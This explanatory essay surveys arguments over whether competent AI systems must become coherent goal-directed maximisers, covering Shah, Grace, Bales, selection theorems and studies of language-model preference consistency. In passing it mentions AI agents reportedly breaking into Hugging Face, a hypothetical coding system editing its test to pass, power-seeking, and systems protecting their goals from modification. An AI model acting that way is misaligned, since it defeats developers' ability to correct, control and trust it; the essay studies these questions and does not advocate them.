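In a 2026 comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky argued that almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that go in circles. He said natural selection does the same to living things, which is why most of them behave in daily life as though they ranked their desires. A system could in principle overwhelmingly prefer histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove that preference. He thought this was also why AI agents had broken into the company Hugging Face that summer, and he concluded that Shah's objection had lost track of the original argument.

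For example, suppose the fruit trader starts each training run with an apple and 100 pence, and its score is the number of pence left at the end. A trader that goes round the circle once scores 97, while one that keeps its apple scores 100. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores higher, so a preference for circular histories would lower the trader's score in every run and would not last.

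One commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matter to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply. The second is that a highly competent agent to which outcomes are what matter will tend to do dangerous things such as seizing resources. Shah's point was that the first part can't be left out, because an agent might have strange desires that it satisfies perfectly without doing anything dangerous, such as a desire to avoid all planning and act at random.

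The commenter accepted that training can supply the missing part, especially reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, which developers already use. By default, he very strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But he knew of no proof that they must, and he thought this left an opening for people trying to make AI safe. He also thought that Yudkowsky's earlier writing tended to assume the missing part without argument. That is a little unfair, since the Arbital article did name reinforcement learning as one of the processes that would remove wasteful taxi rides. But a system that has stopped wasting money may still care about things other than outcomes.

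The commenter was right to insist on a separate premise. Training removes the trader's circular trades because the score counts the money left at the end. If a supervisor instead graded every step, say by how closely a system followed a set procedure for checking a patient's medicines, training would favour some kinds of history over others, whatever happened to the patient. The premise is therefore about what developers will reward. It leaves open whether capable systems have goals by definition, so critics could accept it without dropping their objection. It is the only proposed premise that is both independent of the conclusion and strong enough to rule out the twitching robot.

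It still doesn't imply goals by itself. A trader that keeps its apple may have learned to care about money, or only to refuse swaps, like the program that always guesses one head. Training in many different environments makes the second possibility less likely, because a fixed rule that works in one environment tends to fail in others. Yudkowsky relies on this variety when he claims that training would remove such preferences in an arbitrary environment.

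The participants then disagreed about what "coherence arguments" covers. One wanted it to include all of Yudkowsky's reasoning, because this family of arguments has no better name. The other side used it only for the claim that agents which are effective at steering towards outcomes will act like utility maximisers. They thought the prediction that developers will keep training systems on long tasks was a separate subject. The choice matters little as long as nobody cites a theorem as evidence for the prediction about developers.

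One of them illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market in a classroom. The pupils don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they love making the share prices show their favourite funny numbers. A pupil who pays $67 for a share that his neighbour would sell for $60 has lost money but got the price he wanted. The market will be full of chances to make an easy profit, and anyone who predicted that the pupils would avoid losing money will be wrong.

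One reply is that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to those who want more of it. That may well happen, but it would show which traders survive competition, not that a pupil who is good at getting what he wants must want money.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives three main reasons why someone might expect ruthless AI systems that care only about consequences: competition between systems, competition within a system, and training. He calls all three "directionally valid", but *Foom & Doom 2* lists preferences solely about consequences among three points on which he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky.

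### Outcomes of what kind?

Even if training makes a system care about outcomes, predicting its behaviour requires knowing which ones. Unless defenders of the coherence argument say what the system's preferences are about, its coherence is compatible with anything it might do, and they can't predict anything from it. If they do say, their predictions are only as good as their evidence for that claim, and the theorems provide none. When one commenter remarked that coherence arguments are sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over, Shah replied that this was itself an assumption, and not an obviously true one.

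For example, developers might train a system to write software and reward it whenever the software passes an automatic test. The system might come to care about writing software that works, or about passing the test. Both goals produce the same behaviour as long as writing working software is the only way to pass. If the system discovers that it can edit the test, it may do so if it cares about passing, but it has no reason to if it cares only about working software. It would be coherent either way, so the developers can't infer its goal from its coherence.

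Whether we assign utilities to states or to histories can change a prediction even when we know nothing else about the system. For example, suppose a robot can either shut itself in a cupboard or go into a corridor, and then makes one of three movements. In the corridor, each movement takes it to a different room. In the cupboard, all three leave it where it is. If we assign utilities to the final states at random, drawing each independently from the same continuous distribution, the robot has a three in four chance of preferring the corridor, because three of the four possible final states are rooms. If we assign utilities to histories in the same way, the chance is one in two, because three of the six possible histories go through the corridor.

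- If they attach to the place where the robot ends up, there are four possibilities, the cupboard and three rooms. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the robot goes into the corridor with probability 3/4.
- If they attach to whole histories, there are six, three starting in the cupboard and three in the corridor. The robot goes into the corridor with probability 1/2.

A robot with random preferences about places therefore tends to keep its options open, while one with random preferences about histories doesn't.

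Some people who expect dangerous AI reject the idea that its utility function must be defined only over states. One commenter thought that he and Yudkowsky both expect smart AI systems to maximise a utility function over the whole course of events, not over future states. He described this as a claim about how the systems will think, and said that coherence arguments need an extra step to support it, because they only imply that a system behaves as if it maximised something.

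Critics also have to say what preferences are about. EJT's policy tells an agent never to choose an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. To follow it, the agent needs some way of deciding whether an egg on offer now counts as the same option as an egg it refused earlier. His proposal for systems that accept being shut down addresses this explicitly by limiting their preferences to histories of the same length.

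Goals alone don't settle whether a system will seek power, either. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, challenges what he describes as the usual argument that it will, which is that power is useful for many different goals. How useful power is depends on the goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares have a theorem that the best strategy uses extra resources, but it assumes that the resources let the agent achieve strictly more, and a robot that only needs to reach the storeroom may already have all the electricity it can use. One commenter on Shah's post noted that programs with superhuman skill at chess and Go had not been seen shutting down other programs to get more computing power. Another described how a chess program might learn to do so without knowing that other programs exist, if searching more widely used up the computer's memory and the operating system closed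 other programs to free some. Alex Turner's theorems are more general. They show that, for most reward functions drawn at random, the best policy for an agent that cares enough about the distant future tends to keep more final states within reach, as the robot with random preferences about places did. Turner accepts that for some reward functions the best policy is to twitch or do nothing. He also acknowledges the possible objection that developers don't choose reward functions at random, but he doesn't think it matters much.

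## Does competence push a system towards coherence?

Someone who can't prove that capable systems must have goals can still argue that they will tend to have them. Incoherence makes a system do worse in some way, so the system or its makers have a reason to remove it, and removing it may make the system more goal-directed. Grace (2021) sets out this argument in detail in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

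Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, so coherence can't rule a behaviour out completely. But she argues that it could still make some kinds of behaviour much less likely than others. She also holds that a system's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs. A system can therefore look coherent from outside while its real preferences conflict.

Her example is an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its owner at $5 a week. It then switches to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the classes. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But suppose it wants its owner to have money and a membership, preferably a good one, and weighs these wants differently each time it compares two deals. Then it is wasting a dollar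 a week by its own standards and has a reason to change how it decides.

Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. A system whose preferences conflict gets less of what it wants than it could.
2. The system therefore has a reason to revise its preferences. The people or processes that shape it have a similar reason, and more coherent systems have an advantage over less coherent competitors.
3. The revised preferences will probably resemble the old ones, minus the conflict.
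4. A system without the conflict wastes less effort, so it pushes harder towards whatever it favours.

To illustrate the third step, Grace imagines a system that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. After reform, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to start valuing some elaborate sequence of purchases or an unrelated activity. To illustrate the fourth, she imagines a company that rotates between three chief executives, one of whom expands into textiles while the next cuts everything outside the main business. She concludes that few systems would reform themselves into something like the twitching robot, especially if they began by caring about ordinary things such as money or clicks.

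Grace presents the last two steps as plausible guesses and says nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though she points out that computers have quickly done things that took evolution that long. The pressure also wouldn't remove some odd preferences. A system that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is coherent, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner may want to change it, but only to make its preferences closer to his own.

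### Which preference goes?

Even if the pressure to avoid losses makes a system coherent, it doesn't determine the system's new preferences. Suppose a system that manages a plot of land prefers woodland to pasture, pasture to housing, and housing to woodland, and will pay £1,000 for each switch to a use it prefers. Each full cycle costs it £3,000. It can stop the loss by giving up any one of the three preferences.

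| Preference it gives up | Ranking that remains, best first |
|---|---|
| Woodland over pasture | Pasture, housing, woodland |
| Pasture over housing | Housing, woodland, pasture |
| Housing over woodland | Woodland, pasture, housing |

Each repair saves the same amount of money and keeps two of the original preferences, but each leaves the land in a different use. The other three ways to rank the options without ties each keep only one original preference, so Grace's third step narrows six rankings to three but doesn't choose among them. If the system would pay far more for two of the changes than for the third, it might naturally give up the weakest preference, but no coherence theorem requires it to. It could also become indifferent between all three uses, which would save just as much money and leave it with no goal for the land.

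Grace acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no well-defined right way to repair incoherent preferences, and that what a system does will depend on its design. She also isn't sure that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent, though she guesses that such creatures often do. Her argument only requires the system to end up with some consistent ranking. But then knowing the system's original preferences, and that it would become coherent, wouldn't be enough to predict whether it would plant trees or build houses.

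### Weak goals and strong goals

Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood which view he was arguing against. He agreed that a system that already cares about fairly simple things is better off maximising expected utility, but he denied that a system must care about anything just because it is very intelligent. For example, he doubted that "caring about things" accurately describes GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, or an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists.

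Grace answered by distinguishing two senses of having goals. A system *weakly* has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She argued that superintelligent machines will weakly have goals for various reasons, that anything that weakly has goals has a reason to become an expected-utility maximiser, and that these machines will therefore come to strongly have goals. Shah confirmed that he disputed only the first of these claims and thought the rest of the argument made sense, though neither of them knew how strong the pressure to become an expected-utility maximiser would be.

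After this exchange, a defender no longer has to assume that developers have built a system that relentlessly pursues something. A few weak and conflicting drives would be enough for the pressure towards coherence to act on, and such drives are even more plausible if developers reward systems for outcomes. But the critics asked how competence gives a system goals, and Grace's argument assumes the system already has some.

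Ngo's complaint was more basic. He thought the argument lacked an explanation of what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, and that better probabilistic reasoning couldn't supply one. Grace appeals to preferences inside the system, but suggests in a footnote that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objected that this again defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's argument still applies.

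Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a computer game, where a character dies when the points run out. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that having more is always good, but this wouldn't show whether real people have them. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that similar theorems would be a great advance if they showed doctors how best to decide which patients to treat first, even if nobody could define "damage". Ngo agreed that this would help doctors set priorities, but thought that anyone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would do badly. He feared that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

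Grace's post contains a partial answer to Ngo. In her example, two couples are sitting in parked cars. One is enjoying the rest, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars have behaved identically so far, but only the second is likely to drive off when the couple settles the argument. So a real internal conflict can help predict future behaviour even if past behaviour doesn't reveal it. We could learn about the couple's conflict by listening to them argue. For an AI system, we would have to find something inside it that plays the same role as the argument, and Ngo is right that we know too little about what to look for.

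### What is immunity worth?

One commenter on Grace's post suggested that a system that keeps losing money to one particular trick might install a simple fix for that trick and leave its other preferences alone, which would relieve the pressure to become coherent. Bales makes a more general argument. He accepts that making advanced systems competent will probably make them less exploitable, but he argues that complete immunity to exploitation is probably not worth the resources it would take.

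The benefits of coherence are limited because the losses it protects against may never happen. To exploit the system that manages land, somebody must know that its preferences are circular, want to take advantage of them, and be able to supply what it wants. Bales gives the example of a system with exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, which nobody can exploit without having some of the mineral. A system can also lose money without an opponent, if events happen to offer it the wrong choices in the wrong order, but that gives it a reason to fix only the faults that ordinary events are likely to expose. However, Bales notes that an opponent with access to an AI system's source code might find its faults more easily than anyone could find a person's.

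A perfectly coherent system could still be exploited in most of the ways people exploit one another. Fraudsters lie, well-informed investors profit from badly informed ones, and governments threaten force. None of these methods depends on the victim having circular preferences, so an opponent who can't run a money pump can still use them.

Effort spent removing a system's inconsistent preferences could instead go into teaching it to understand financial markets, which might save it more money. Coherence can also take a lot of computation. If a system distinguishes possible situations by 30 yes-or-no facts, it has over a billion situations to consider for each action, and describing the world in any detail would take far more than 30 facts. A system that only acts as if it maximised expected utility has the same problem, since it must somehow have arrived at the same answers. Bales doesn't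 think this is decisive, because a system can use a coarser description of the world or approximate the right answer. But both options have drawbacks too.

He also suggests that greater intelligence may make coherence harder to achieve, because an agent that notices finer differences will have preferences about more things. With ten options, there are 120 sets of three that might form a cycle of preferences, and with a hundred there are 161,700.

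### Three directors

Bales uses company boards, which face strong commercial pressure to make good decisions, as evidence that organisations can succeed without being coherent. Suppose a board has to choose between offices in Leeds, Cardiff and Bristol, and its three directors rank them as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bristol | Leeds | Cardiff |
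| Bob | Leeds | Cardiff | Bristol |
| Carol | Cardiff | Bristol | Leeds |

Each director's ranking is consistent. But Alice and Bob outvote Carol to choose Leeds over Cardiff, Bob and Carol outvote Alice to choose Cardiff over Bristol, and Alice and Carol outvote Bob to choose Bristol over Leeds. If the directors in each majority thought the site they preferred was worth the cost of moving, the board could vote for three moves, pay for them all, and end up back in its original office.

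Companies use majority voting anyway. Bales infers that the risk of exploitation is small in practice, or that voting has benefits that outweigh it. Both are plausible. If each director were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, independently of the others, the votes would form a cycle in only 12 of the 216 combinations, about 6%. A board can also refuse to reopen a question it has settled, but it could then lose in another way, because whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the votes form a cycle and the board compares two cities first, then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

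The example is weak evidence about AI, and Bales calls this part of his case "handwavey". Competition between companies can't remove majority voting if all the competitors use it. Voting also shares power among people who don't trust one another, which a single program may not need to do. The comparison fits better if an AI system consists of many agents that decide together. The example does show that a process that rewards success can leave an inconsistency in place for a long time if the inconsistency seldom does harm.

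An incoherent organisation isn't necessarily harmless. A board that can't agree on an office, for example, may still be very good at making money. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that if the US Congress could achieve almost anything it wanted, it would pursue instrumental subgoals (things that are useful for many ends) effectively, despite being incoherent.

### Repairs that a system would resist

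Omohundro expected machines to remove their own inconsistencies by rewriting their code. Bales is unsure whether we should expect this, so he bases his version of the argument on outside pressure instead. His example of a successor system gives a reason to doubt it.

Suppose the system that manages land is training its replacement. To stop the losses, it could train the replacement to rank woodland above pasture and pasture above housing. The replacement would then pay to turn housing into woodland, which the original system would see as paying to make things worse, because it prefers housing to woodland. The other two repairs cause the same problem with a different pair of land uses, because each of them also removes one of the original system's preferences. Bales assumes that the system cares about what happens to the land no matter who manages it. If it cared only about its own decisions,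 its successor's choices need not matter to it.

The same reasoning applies to a system that considers rewriting itself. Omohundro also predicted that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because a system whose goals changed would stop working towards its present ones. A system with conflicting preferences has no utility function to protect yet, but the same motive gives it a reason to keep those preferences. The drive to preserve goals can therefore work against the drive to make them consistent. The result may depend on how much the conflict costs. A system that loses £3,000 a day has a strong reason to accept one of the three repairs, while one that might lose £3,000 someday has very little reason to.

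### Where the pressure might fail

Yudkowsky gave a probability of 85% to the claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. It isn't clear whether the remaining 15% reflected doubt about the argument or an allowance for exceptions. Wei Dai, whose work Bales cites, described three ways the claim could be false.

First, no training process can test a system in every situation. A trading program that has learned never to pay for a circular trade in fruit might still pay for one in electricity contracts. Dai cautions that training on a wide enough range of situations might produce a system that explicitly calculates expected utility and keeps doing so in unfamiliar ones. It would then be coherent there too, but its goals might be very hard to predict.

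Second, developers might train a system to use little computing power, as Drexler has recommended for safety. Removing a rare inconsistency might then not be worth the computing power it takes. But computing gets cheaper over time, and if all developers limited its use for safety, the first to stop would gain a large advantage.

The third possibility is that the developers want the system to stay incoherent because they don't know of an acceptable way to make it coherent. Dai's example is Peter Eckersley's proposal for an AI that is uncertain about ethics. It would contain several parts, each representing a moral theory, and would pick one at random to make each decision. But one part might use its turn to rewrite the whole system to follow its own theory, or several might agree to merge. Either way, the system would become coherent against its developers' wishes, and the theory that got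 control first might decide its goals.

All three cases depend on how a system develops, which theorems about ideal agents leave out.

### Theorems about what selection produces

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2021) proposed a research programme to fill this gap. He asked what kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or economic competition will produce in a broad class of environments. A *selection theorem* answers part of this question, such as what form an agent's goals take or whether the agent needs an internal model of the world.

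Wentworth counts coherence theorems as early examples of selection theorems, but thinks neither their assumptions nor their conclusions quite fit real agents. When Shah summarised them as showing that selection favours expected-utility maximisers, Wentworth replied that they make implicit assumptions too strong to apply to humans. One is that the agent has no internal state, such as a memory that affects its preferences. He added that systems trained by reinforcement learning often have internal state too.

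Another of his examples, the Kelly criterion, gives a more definite result. It applies to repeated bets in which winnings and losses multiply, like the coin toss that raises a stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. In the long run, gamblers who bet as if maximising the logarithm of their wealth almost always end up richer than those who follow other fixed strategies. A market that selects for wealth would therefore fill up with people who bet that way, whatever they wanted the money for. Selection favours a particular way of betting here because the environment rewards one thing, wealth, whereas the land manager's losses gave it no reason to prefer one repair over another.

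A more recent result is about beliefs. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that does well on average across a suitable range of prediction tasks must have something like a model of the world, and a memory when it can't observe everything. The proof turns each prediction into a bet on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. An agent's *regret* is the proportion by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

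Suppose the event has a 90% chance of happening, and the agent bets against it one time in ten. The agent's chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that always bets on the event has a 0.9 chance of winning, so the first agent's regret is 1 − 0.82/0.9, or about 9%. If it bet against the event half the time, its regret would be about 44%. An agent with low regret therefore can't often bet against the likelier outcome when the chances are far from even.

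To see why the agent needs memory, suppose a robot is looking at a closed cupboard. If it saw someone put a cup inside, there is a 90% chance of finding one there, and if it saw someone take the cup out, there is a 10% chance. A robot that can't remember which it saw has to bet the same way in both cases. Whatever it bets, its regret will average 44%, because the two cases call for opposite bets.

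This result comes closer than the older theorems to showing that competence requires a certain internal structure, and it assumes neither perfect performance nor axioms about preferences. But the goal comes from the tasks, because Nayebi assumes that winning the bets is what counts and shows what an agent has to know to win them. He also stresses that the required structure depends on the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

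Progress on the wider programme has been slow. A researcher who reviewed Wentworth's post about two years later thought it valuable and concluded that any argument about coherence should come down to an argument about selection, but he had seen little new work on such theorems since the post.

### What survives

Bales rejects the claim that advanced systems will never be exploitable, and argues only that pressure towards competence will push them to approximate an unexploitable agent as far as limits on computation allow. On this view, the approximation will tend to be better in situations a system is likely to meet, and better still where exploitation is a serious risk. Since these systems will deal mostly with people, they might behave like expected-utility maximisers in most interactions with humans, as Arbital also predicts, but less reliably elsewhere.

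If Bales is right, a system that manages land would probably stop paying £3,000 to end up where it started, at least after a few dealers had noticed its circular preferences. It might keep circular preferences about things that nobody offers it.

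## Are today's AI systems becoming more coherent?

If competence really pushes systems towards coherence, as Grace argues and Bales partly accepts, the effect may already be visible in systems that developers have made steadily more capable. Researchers have looked for it mainly in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents. But "coherence" refers to at least three properties in their studies:

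- *consistent answers*, when a model's choices all fit one ranking of the options;
- *low randomness*, when a model does the same thing each time it gets the same task;
- *steady pursuit of an outcome*, when a model keeps working towards something as circumstances change.

Consistent preferences, non-random behavior and pursuit of a goal are separate properties, and a system can have one without the others. A program that always picks the first option on a list isn't random, but its choice between two options changes when their order is swapped. A chess program that picks its openings at random plays differently from game to game but still plays to win. The theorems are about consistent preferences, while the critics are mostly asking whether a system pursues a goal.

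### A utility function for a chatbot

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models state consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as a reply. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders to measure how often a model chose each outcome.

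They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the model should choose *x* over *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both variances are 1, an outcome with an average utility one unit higher should win 76% of the time, and one that is two units higher should win 92% of the time.

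Mazeika and colleagues used this set-up to score four things:

- **Completeness:** how decisively a model chose, on average, whatever the order of the options.
- **Transitivity:** how often three outcomes picked at random formed a cycle.
- **Fit to a utility function:** how well the fitted utilities predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting.
- **Expected utility:** how close the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came to the average utility of its prizes.

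All four scores improved as models got better at MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the trios formed cycles.

The low rate of cycles is a real regularity, since a model that chose at random between each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of the trios. But many trios are easy to rank, such as the asteroid, the kayak and a fall in global poverty. A money pump needs only one cycle, and 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million trios, so a rate of 1% would still allow about 207,000 cycles.

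The completeness score can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, so it doesn't measure the kind of completeness at issue in the dispute about money pumps. A model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes might have either, and only a test like EJT's with the egg and the album could show which.

The result on gambles is the most relevant to the axioms, but it is hard to interpret. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the distance between two utilities comes from choices between gambles, while in the fitted function it comes largely from how often the model's answers flip. The theory gives no reason for the two scales to agree, so it is striking that they come closer together in more capable models. For the same reason, a mismatch in a weaker model might come from the difference between the scales rather than a violation of independence.

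Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, which resembles Omohundro's prediction that systems will protect their goals. The researchers say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values. A model's preferences can apparently be consistent and still be easy to change. When the researchers trained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

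### When the options change places

Even the strongest models sometimes chose an option by its position. When they had no firm preference between two outcomes, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues think the models express indifference this way when they have to choose. Counting such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities predict other choices much better, which supports this interpretation.

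But in any single choice the options come in some order, and an average over both orders doesn't show how the model chooses in either one. Suppose a model reliably prefers an egg with a dollar to an egg alone, but takes whichever option is listed first when one of them is the album. If the model has the egg and the dollar, a dealer could offer to swap them for the album, listing the album first, and then offer to swap the album for the egg alone, listing the egg first. The model would accept both trades and lose a dollar. Whether real models can be exploited this way depends on whether they still choose by position when one option is slightly improved, which the averages don't show.

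Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for a number instead of words. All five models changed some of their answers. The average shift in a model's apparent opinions was often larger than the standard deviation between the countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

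Khan and colleagues also repeated a part of the earlier study that had attracted attention, in which GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When they let a model answer that it was indifferent, the ranking of lives by country did not reappear.

Mazeika and colleagues had themselves checked GPT-4o and its smaller version by translating the questions into other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. The fitted utilities hardly changed. The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to, because a model's ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay much the same even if many close comparisons flip. The choice between lives in one country and lives in another may be one of those close comparisons. Large models seem to answer easy questions consistently, but their answers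 to hard ones depend a good deal on the wording.

### One ranking with noise, or several rankings?

The fitted utility function treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They used four wordings of the question and presented the items in both orders.

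If a model has one ranking and every item has the same kind of noise, its choices should become more reliable as items get further apart. For example, if it picks the first joke over the second 80% of the time, and the second over the third 70% of the time, it should pick the first over the third at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule far more often than noise could explain. The violations remained when both the wording and the order were fixed, so they weren't due to position alone. GPT-OSS, for instance, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

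This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues' model as directly as Chawla and colleagues suggest, because that model lets each outcome have its own amount of noise. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The first beats the second 92% of the time and the second beats the third 63% of the time, but the first beats the third only 74% of the time. That breaks the rule even though the ranking is consistent. The model can't produce a full cycle like the one with the athlete, though.

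Chawla and colleagues think a model contains several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that a different one may determine each answer. The combined answers can then form a cycle, like the votes of Bales's three directors. The researchers estimated how many rankings each model needs, where 1.0 means one ranking is enough. The models below are in order of size, and the number after each name is how many billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has.

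| Model | Runaway car | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, 7 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 12 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6, 35 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The numbers are rough. The fitting procedure worked poorly for four of the 28 entries, and in trials on artificial data it became unreliable when there were five rankings. Size doesn't predict the result well. The two largest models often need only one ranking, but so does Gemma 3, the second smallest. All seven models are much smaller than the largest in the 2025 study, so the results don't show whether the trend towards consistency has continued among today's largest models.

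Two of the four areas are about facts. If a model's answers about city populations form a cycle, the problem is in its beliefs, not its preferences. This kind of inconsistency might disappear just because the model learns more, with no change in its goals.

### Prices that don't add up

Several 2026 studies asked models about money, which is closer to the situations in the exploitation argument. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Developers already use such estimates to build agents that shop on someone's behalf. If the estimates were consistent, the difference between what the person would pay for two hotels would equal the payment that would make them willing to swap one for the other. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent mismatches,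 and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully represent the judgments.

A mismatch of this kind is enough for a money pump if an agent will trade at every price it states. Suppose the model values one hotel room at £120 and another at £90, but gives £10 as enough compensation for moving from the first to the second. An agent trading at these prices would buy the first room for £120, swap it for the second and £10, and sell the second for £90, leaving it with no room and £20 less. However, the model is judging what another person wants, so its answers could be inconsistent even if its own preferences are consistent.

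*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' own choices between risky investments. It reports that the models responded to the economic content like textbook rational agents and had recognisable attitudes to risk. But they often gave different weights to identical portfolios when the labels or positions changed. Treating an option as equal to itself is the most basic requirement of consistency, and an agent can fail it even if its attitude to risk is orderly.

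Models' choices also depend on context. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models acted as travel agents choosing between options, and information about the user in the prompt strongly shifted the preferences their choices revealed. Some of this shift is sensible, since a travel agent should choose differently for different customers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that the results of such rationality tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It recommends treating them as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence of a stable utility function.

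None of these studies tested whether a model would accept a series of trades that left it with a sure loss. They found that current models have the kind of inconsistent preferences a money pump exploits, but a model might still refuse some of the trades, especially if it could remember the earlier ones.

### The hot mess hypothesis

A 2023 blog post by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein brought the second property, low randomness, to prominence. He proposed what he called the hot mess theory, that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and are less well described by a single goal. If he is right, powerful AI systems would be more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly.

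His first evidence was a survey. One group of people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. In each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, so it is weak evidence about behaviour. For example, someone who knows a great deal about a famous person will also know more of the ways that person contradicts himself.

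Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, tested the idea on models in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They split each model's errors into *bias*, the error that remains after averaging its attempts, and *variance*, the error that comes from differences between attempts. If a model gives the same wrong answer thirty times, its error is all bias, but if it gives different wrong answers, much of the error is variance. They define "error-incoherence" as the share of the total error that is variance.

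They ran at least 30 attempts per question on science and general knowledge tests, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The results were:

- The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors.
- This held even for different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more random than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.
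- Within the Qwen3 family, larger models became less random on easy questions. On the hardest they became slightly more so, though this trend was noisy.
- Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to the number averaged. But an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions and try again.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. They infer that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

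The word "incoherent" can mislead here, because the measure is a ratio. Consider two imaginary models:

| | Bias | Variance | Total error | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Stronger model | 5 | 15 | 20 | 75% |

The stronger model is less random than the weaker one and makes far fewer consistent mistakes. It counts as more incoherent only because its consistent mistakes have fallen faster than its randomness. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can have a lower error rate and a higher error-incoherence, but readers of their headline conclusion might easily miss this.

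RobertM (2026) made this complaint, among others, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, posted on LessWrong in February, a few days after the paper appeared. He called the paper's technical definition of "incoherence" uninteresting and accused the paper of exploiting the word's ordinary meaning. He also argued that the experiments couldn't support conclusions about how hard it will be to align future systems, even if the results had been the opposite.

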